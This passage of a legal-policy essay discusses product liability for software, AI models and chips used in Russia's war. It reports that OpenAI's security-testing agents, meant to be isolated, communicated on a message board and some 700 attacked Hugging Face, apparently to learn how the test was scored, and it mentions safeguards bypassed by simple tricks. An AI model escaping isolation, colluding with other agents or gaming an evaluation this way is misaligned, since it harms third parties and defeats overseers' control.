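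The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or is used over the internet, and that the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A component can be physical or digital. If a defective component makes the final product defective, the victim can claim from the maker of either. The component's maker has a defence if the defect came from the final product's design or from the instructions of the company that designed it.

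Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used only for professional purposes. For example, a hospital could not use it to claim for its own losses after a cyberattack, but a patient injured in the attack might be able to.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity, so volunteers who write flight software should not be liable under it. If a drone company builds their code into a drone it sells, the company is liable for defects in the code and cannot recover the damages from the volunteers under the directive.

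Open-weight models are harder to classify. The directive describes open-source software as software that people can freely use, change and share, so a model whose licence forbids military use may not qualify. A company that gives the weights away while selling a hosted version may also be acting commercially. Courts will have to decide whether the free download and the paid service belong to the same business.

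A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. According to the directive's introduction, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a worker losing concentration or a child playing with a machine. Turning a camera drone into one that drops bombs is very different from these examples, so a motor that works normally in such a drone is unlikely to count as defective, even though its maker could foresee the attack.

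Some products, however, should resist deliberate abuse. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, so a manufacturer whose home camera has a security flaw cannot owe less because a burglar exploited it. But the manufacturer is liable only if the product was defective, and the fact that someone abused it doesn't prove that it was.

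The hardest case may be one in which an AI model refuses to help with an attack until the user tries a simple trick. The victim could argue that people are entitled to expect safeguards that withstand well-known tricks. The developer could reply that no safeguard is perfect and that this one met the standard of the time. If the developer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered, the court must presume that the model was defective, but the developer may try to prove otherwise.

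The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely. These rules would help someone suing over an AI model, but would do little for victims of the Texas chips, which were probably not defective and reached Russia through other markets.

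### Lawsuits over AI

Lawsuits over hosted AI models often start with better evidence than lawsuits over chips, because the supplier may have a full record of the user's conversations. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened his delusion that she was spying on him. If a supplier has kept the conversations, a jury can confirm which company's product the user had and read what the model told him before the crime. The jury still has to decide whether he would have committed the crime anyway.

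California's lawsuit against OpenAI differs from all of these because no customer caused the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) on computer security, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

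California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). OpenAI was running the agents itself, so it cannot blame a smuggler or a dishonest user. Its position is like that of a chemical company whose own plant has leaked, unlike that of van Anraat, whose customer made the poison.

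That makes cause in fact much easier to establish, because without OpenAI's test these agents would not have attacked Hugging Face. The parties are more likely to dispute what OpenAI should have expected and how well it should have isolated the agents. OpenAI may argue that its agents were unpredictable, which is a better defence here than in a misuse case. But a company that tests agents' ability to break into computers has an obvious reason to prepare for them to escape the test.

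Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco over harm that has not happened yet, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings are useful evidence that the companies foresaw a danger, but they do not show that a particular business practice is unlawful or that a court should decide whether the research continues.

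### Should more suppliers be liable?

Supporters of wider liability argue that suppliers will take more care if carelessness costs them money. Watts told the Kyiv Independent that he wants to make the trade "so expensive and painful that companies are forced to act". Export fines give companies some reason to act, but regulators have limited staff, while victims have a strong reason to investigate their own injuries.

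Victims also have few other ways to seek redress. They can't realistically collect damages from the Russian army, and the Texas plaintiffs pointed out that Ukrainian courts cannot force American companies to produce documents or witnesses. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* criticises the Court for using *Cisco* to effectively overrule, without openly admitting it, the earlier decision that had left room for new claims.

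The evidence problem is perhaps their best argument. A victim may need a company's sales records to show which distributor handled a chip, but in an American court, the victim usually gets those records only after the case survives a motion to dismiss. If the judge dismisses the case because the victim cannot explain how the chip reached Russia, the victim does not get the records that might explain it.

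Opponents reply that courts should not be judging wars. The chip companies argued that private lawsuits would interfere with the president's control of foreign policy. A jury in Dallas might punish a company for selling to a country that the U.S. government was trying to win over. This objection is weaker when the government has already banned the sale, because the jury is then enforcing the government's own policy.

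The size of the damages is a more practical worry. Suppose a chip earns its maker $1, one in a million ends up in a missile, and each missile causes $20 million of harm. Full liability would cost the maker $20 per chip. The maker might stop selling to any country near a war, or abandon the product. Supporters can answer that negligence law makes only careless companies pay, but juries make mistakes. A careful company that expects to lose one case in ten would still face a cost of $2 per chip.

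Negligence is a better main claim against suppliers than aiding and abetting because it depends on what a supplier should have known. The test of actual knowledge used for aiding and abetting would reward suppliers for not investigating their distributors.

A moderate reform would shift the burden of proof in a narrow group of cases. The victim would have to show that the company's part was in the weapon and that the company had ignored a specific warning about the route the part probably took. The company would then have to open its sales records and show that acting on the warning would not have helped. If the evidence remained uncertain, the court could award damages in proportion to the probability that it would have. A company that kept supplying a distributor it had been warned about could no longer win simply because the victim had never seen its records. A chipmaker whose products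 reached Russia despite reasonable checks would owe nothing.
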